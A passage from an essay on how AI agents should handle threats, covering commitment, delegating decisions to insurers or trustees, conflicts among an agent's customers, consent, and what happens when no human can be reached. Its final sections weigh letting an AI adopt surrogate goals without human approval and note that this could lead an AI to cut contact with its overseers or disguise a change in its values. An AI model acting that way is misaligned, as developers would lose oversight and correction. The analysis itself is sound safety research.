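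A software agent often loses almost nothing by waiting, so 12 may still be enough to attract it. Alice's agent could also make the delay painful by doing a little more damage each day. Schelling notes that landlords similarly remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. The worst case is when the threatener has bound itself to a one-day deadline before it discovers the delay. Bob then suffers the full harm, even though he is willing to pay and Alice would rather have the money.

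Bob could instead give the decision to a third party, such as an insurer or a board of trustees, and Alice's agent would then make its demand to them. Schelling observed that a contract with a third party mainly moves the negotiation to that party, which helps only if they are harder to reach or have less reason to concede. He imagined institutions whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. An insurer with thousands of customers is roughly in that position, since meeting a demand for payment over one customer invites threats against the rest.

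Dividing the authority among several trustees might also help. Corts and Neher (2006), in *Credible Delegation*, found that delegating to several separately owned firms can create a credible commitment even if the contracts are hidden or renegotiable. Each firm will accept only certain contracts, because the others might renegotiate theirs. Their model concerns business decisions, so it doesn't show that several trustees would protect Bob, but it suggests that several independent trustees could be harder to sway than one.

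Alice's agent might then threaten the trustees. Schelling points out that rotating watchmen, or assigning them in random pairs, protects them from threats as well as bribes. Bob could similarly use a randomly chosen panel of trustees whose names are kept secret. But trustees who won't suffer the harm themselves may be too willing to let Bob suffer it.

An insurer could spread financial losses across its customers. If a tenth of threateners ignored the agent's policy, each customer would pay about 10 per encounter, and nobody would bear a loss of 100 alone. Threateners could respond by choosing harms that money can't repair.

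### When an agent's principals want different things

Suppose the same agent serves Bob, Carol and a thousand other customers, and Alice's agent has just threatened Bob. Bob wants their agent to pay, but Carol, who may be threatened next, wants it to refuse. Bob's employees would lose their jobs if his business failed, but none of them chose the agent or its policy.

Letting each customer choose a policy works reasonably well if threateners can see the choices. Customers who chose to pay would attract threats, while responsive threateners would leave the others alone. If threateners can't tell the customers apart and enough of them pay, threatening everyone becomes profitable, and those who chose to refuse suffer the harm. Even when the choices are visible, one customer's choice still affects the others, because every payment gives threateners more money to spend on their next attack.

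The argument for holding Bob to his earlier consent is that he knew the odds when he chose refusal, and he may have escaped many threats because threateners believed he would refuse. Carol accepted the same risk on the understanding that he had too. If the agent pays for Bob now, it lets her down and gives more weight to a decision he made under threat than to one he made freely.

But people can usually withdraw their consent to a risk to their own bodies. Volunteers can leave a medical trial at any time, even if leaving spoils the results. Bob's consent is therefore a much stronger reason for refusing when he would lose money than when he would lose his life. It is no reason for letting his employees suffer, since they never consented.

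Someone who wanted to minimise total harm would count Bob's suffering equally with everyone else's. This view protects possible future victims, who can't plead their own case because nobody yet knows who they are. Bob is visibly frightened, while Carol may not know that a payment would put her in danger. By the earlier calculation, the agent should refuse if paying for Bob would lead to at least three more threats like his.

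When lives are at stake, the same reasoning can favour paying. Suppose Bob will die if the agent refuses, and each further threat has a 10% chance of ending in a death even if the victim pays. Paying for Bob would then cause more deaths than it prevented only if it led to more than ten further threats. But nobody knows how many threats one payment causes. Even the hostage data, which cover decades, couldn't show whether refusing to pay saves lives overall.

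Another argument is that the agent owes it to Bob to pay, because he trusted it with his safety and it has the money to save him. We wouldn't expect a doctor to let a patient die because treating her might encourage other people to take risks. Bob will certainly suffer if the agent refuses, whereas the later harms from paying depend on what other threateners decide to do, and those threateners would be to blame. Refusing would also use Bob's suffering to advertise a policy that mostly protects other people.

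This argument is most convincing if the agent serves only Bob. An agent that also serves Carol has promised to protect her too, and it isn't obvious why that promise should count for less because the danger to her comes later. The argument is also weaker if Bob agreed to the policy and benefited from it for years. It remains strong if he didn't understand what he was agreeing to, or if the developer chose the policy for him.

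People who never consented are the hardest to protect. The agent could make an exception and pay whenever the harm would fall on them. But a threatener that knew this would threaten Bob's employees instead of Bob, or a hospital's patients instead of the hospital, so the exception would make them the best targets. Alternatively, someone could choose for them as a guardian would, by asking which policy leaves them safest overall. That may protect them better, but they still wouldn't have consented. The person choosing also shouldn't be someone who saves money when the agent refuses to pay.

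### What if the agent can't reach anyone?

Any arrangement that asks Bob needs a default for when he doesn't answer. Alice's agent has a reason to jam his phone before making its threat if the default is to pay, and a reason to keep him reachable if the default is to refuse. Schelling made a similar point about kidnappers, who can't collect a ransom if they can't contact the victim's family, and suggested a "perhaps impractical" law that would confine friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. Being unreachable protects people only if the threatener knows they are unreachable before committing, so a refusal default could still get Bob hurt if his phone failed by accident.

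The same problem arises if an AI needs human approval to change its values and a war has killed everyone who could approve. DiGiovanni proposes an exception that would let the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it can't consult a human. He thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment, in which the AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

Developers wrote the rule to keep humans in control, and the case for the exception is that it can't do this once nobody is left to consult. It then only prevents the AI from protecting whatever those humans cared about that still exists. A well-chosen surrogate goal concerns something that matters to nobody, so adopting one should do little damage.

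However, the AI would have to judge for itself whether both conditions were met. A faulty AI could describe an ordinary change of values as a surrogate goal, and nobody would be there to check. The exception would also give an AI that wanted different values a reason to cut off contact with its overseers, and a threatener that preferred the surrogate as a target would have a reason to help. Surrogate goals can also have side effects. In the experiments with language models, fine-tuning the models to have a surrogate goal changed how they responded to money burning in accidental fires.

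The exception might also take effect too late if an AI has to adopt surrogate goals before it makes other bargaining commitments, because an AI in the middle of a war has probably already made many such commitments.

Developers could keep the bar and still avoid most of the problem by approving a surrogate goal in advance, while people are available to test it. They could also train the AI to respond to surrogate threats as it would to real ones, which doesn't require changing its values. Either way, the AI wouldn't need to change itself after losing contact. The main weakness is that developers have to choose the surrogate before they know who will make the threats. If it turns out to be a poor substitute for the real target, the AI can't replace it until someone is there to approve the change.
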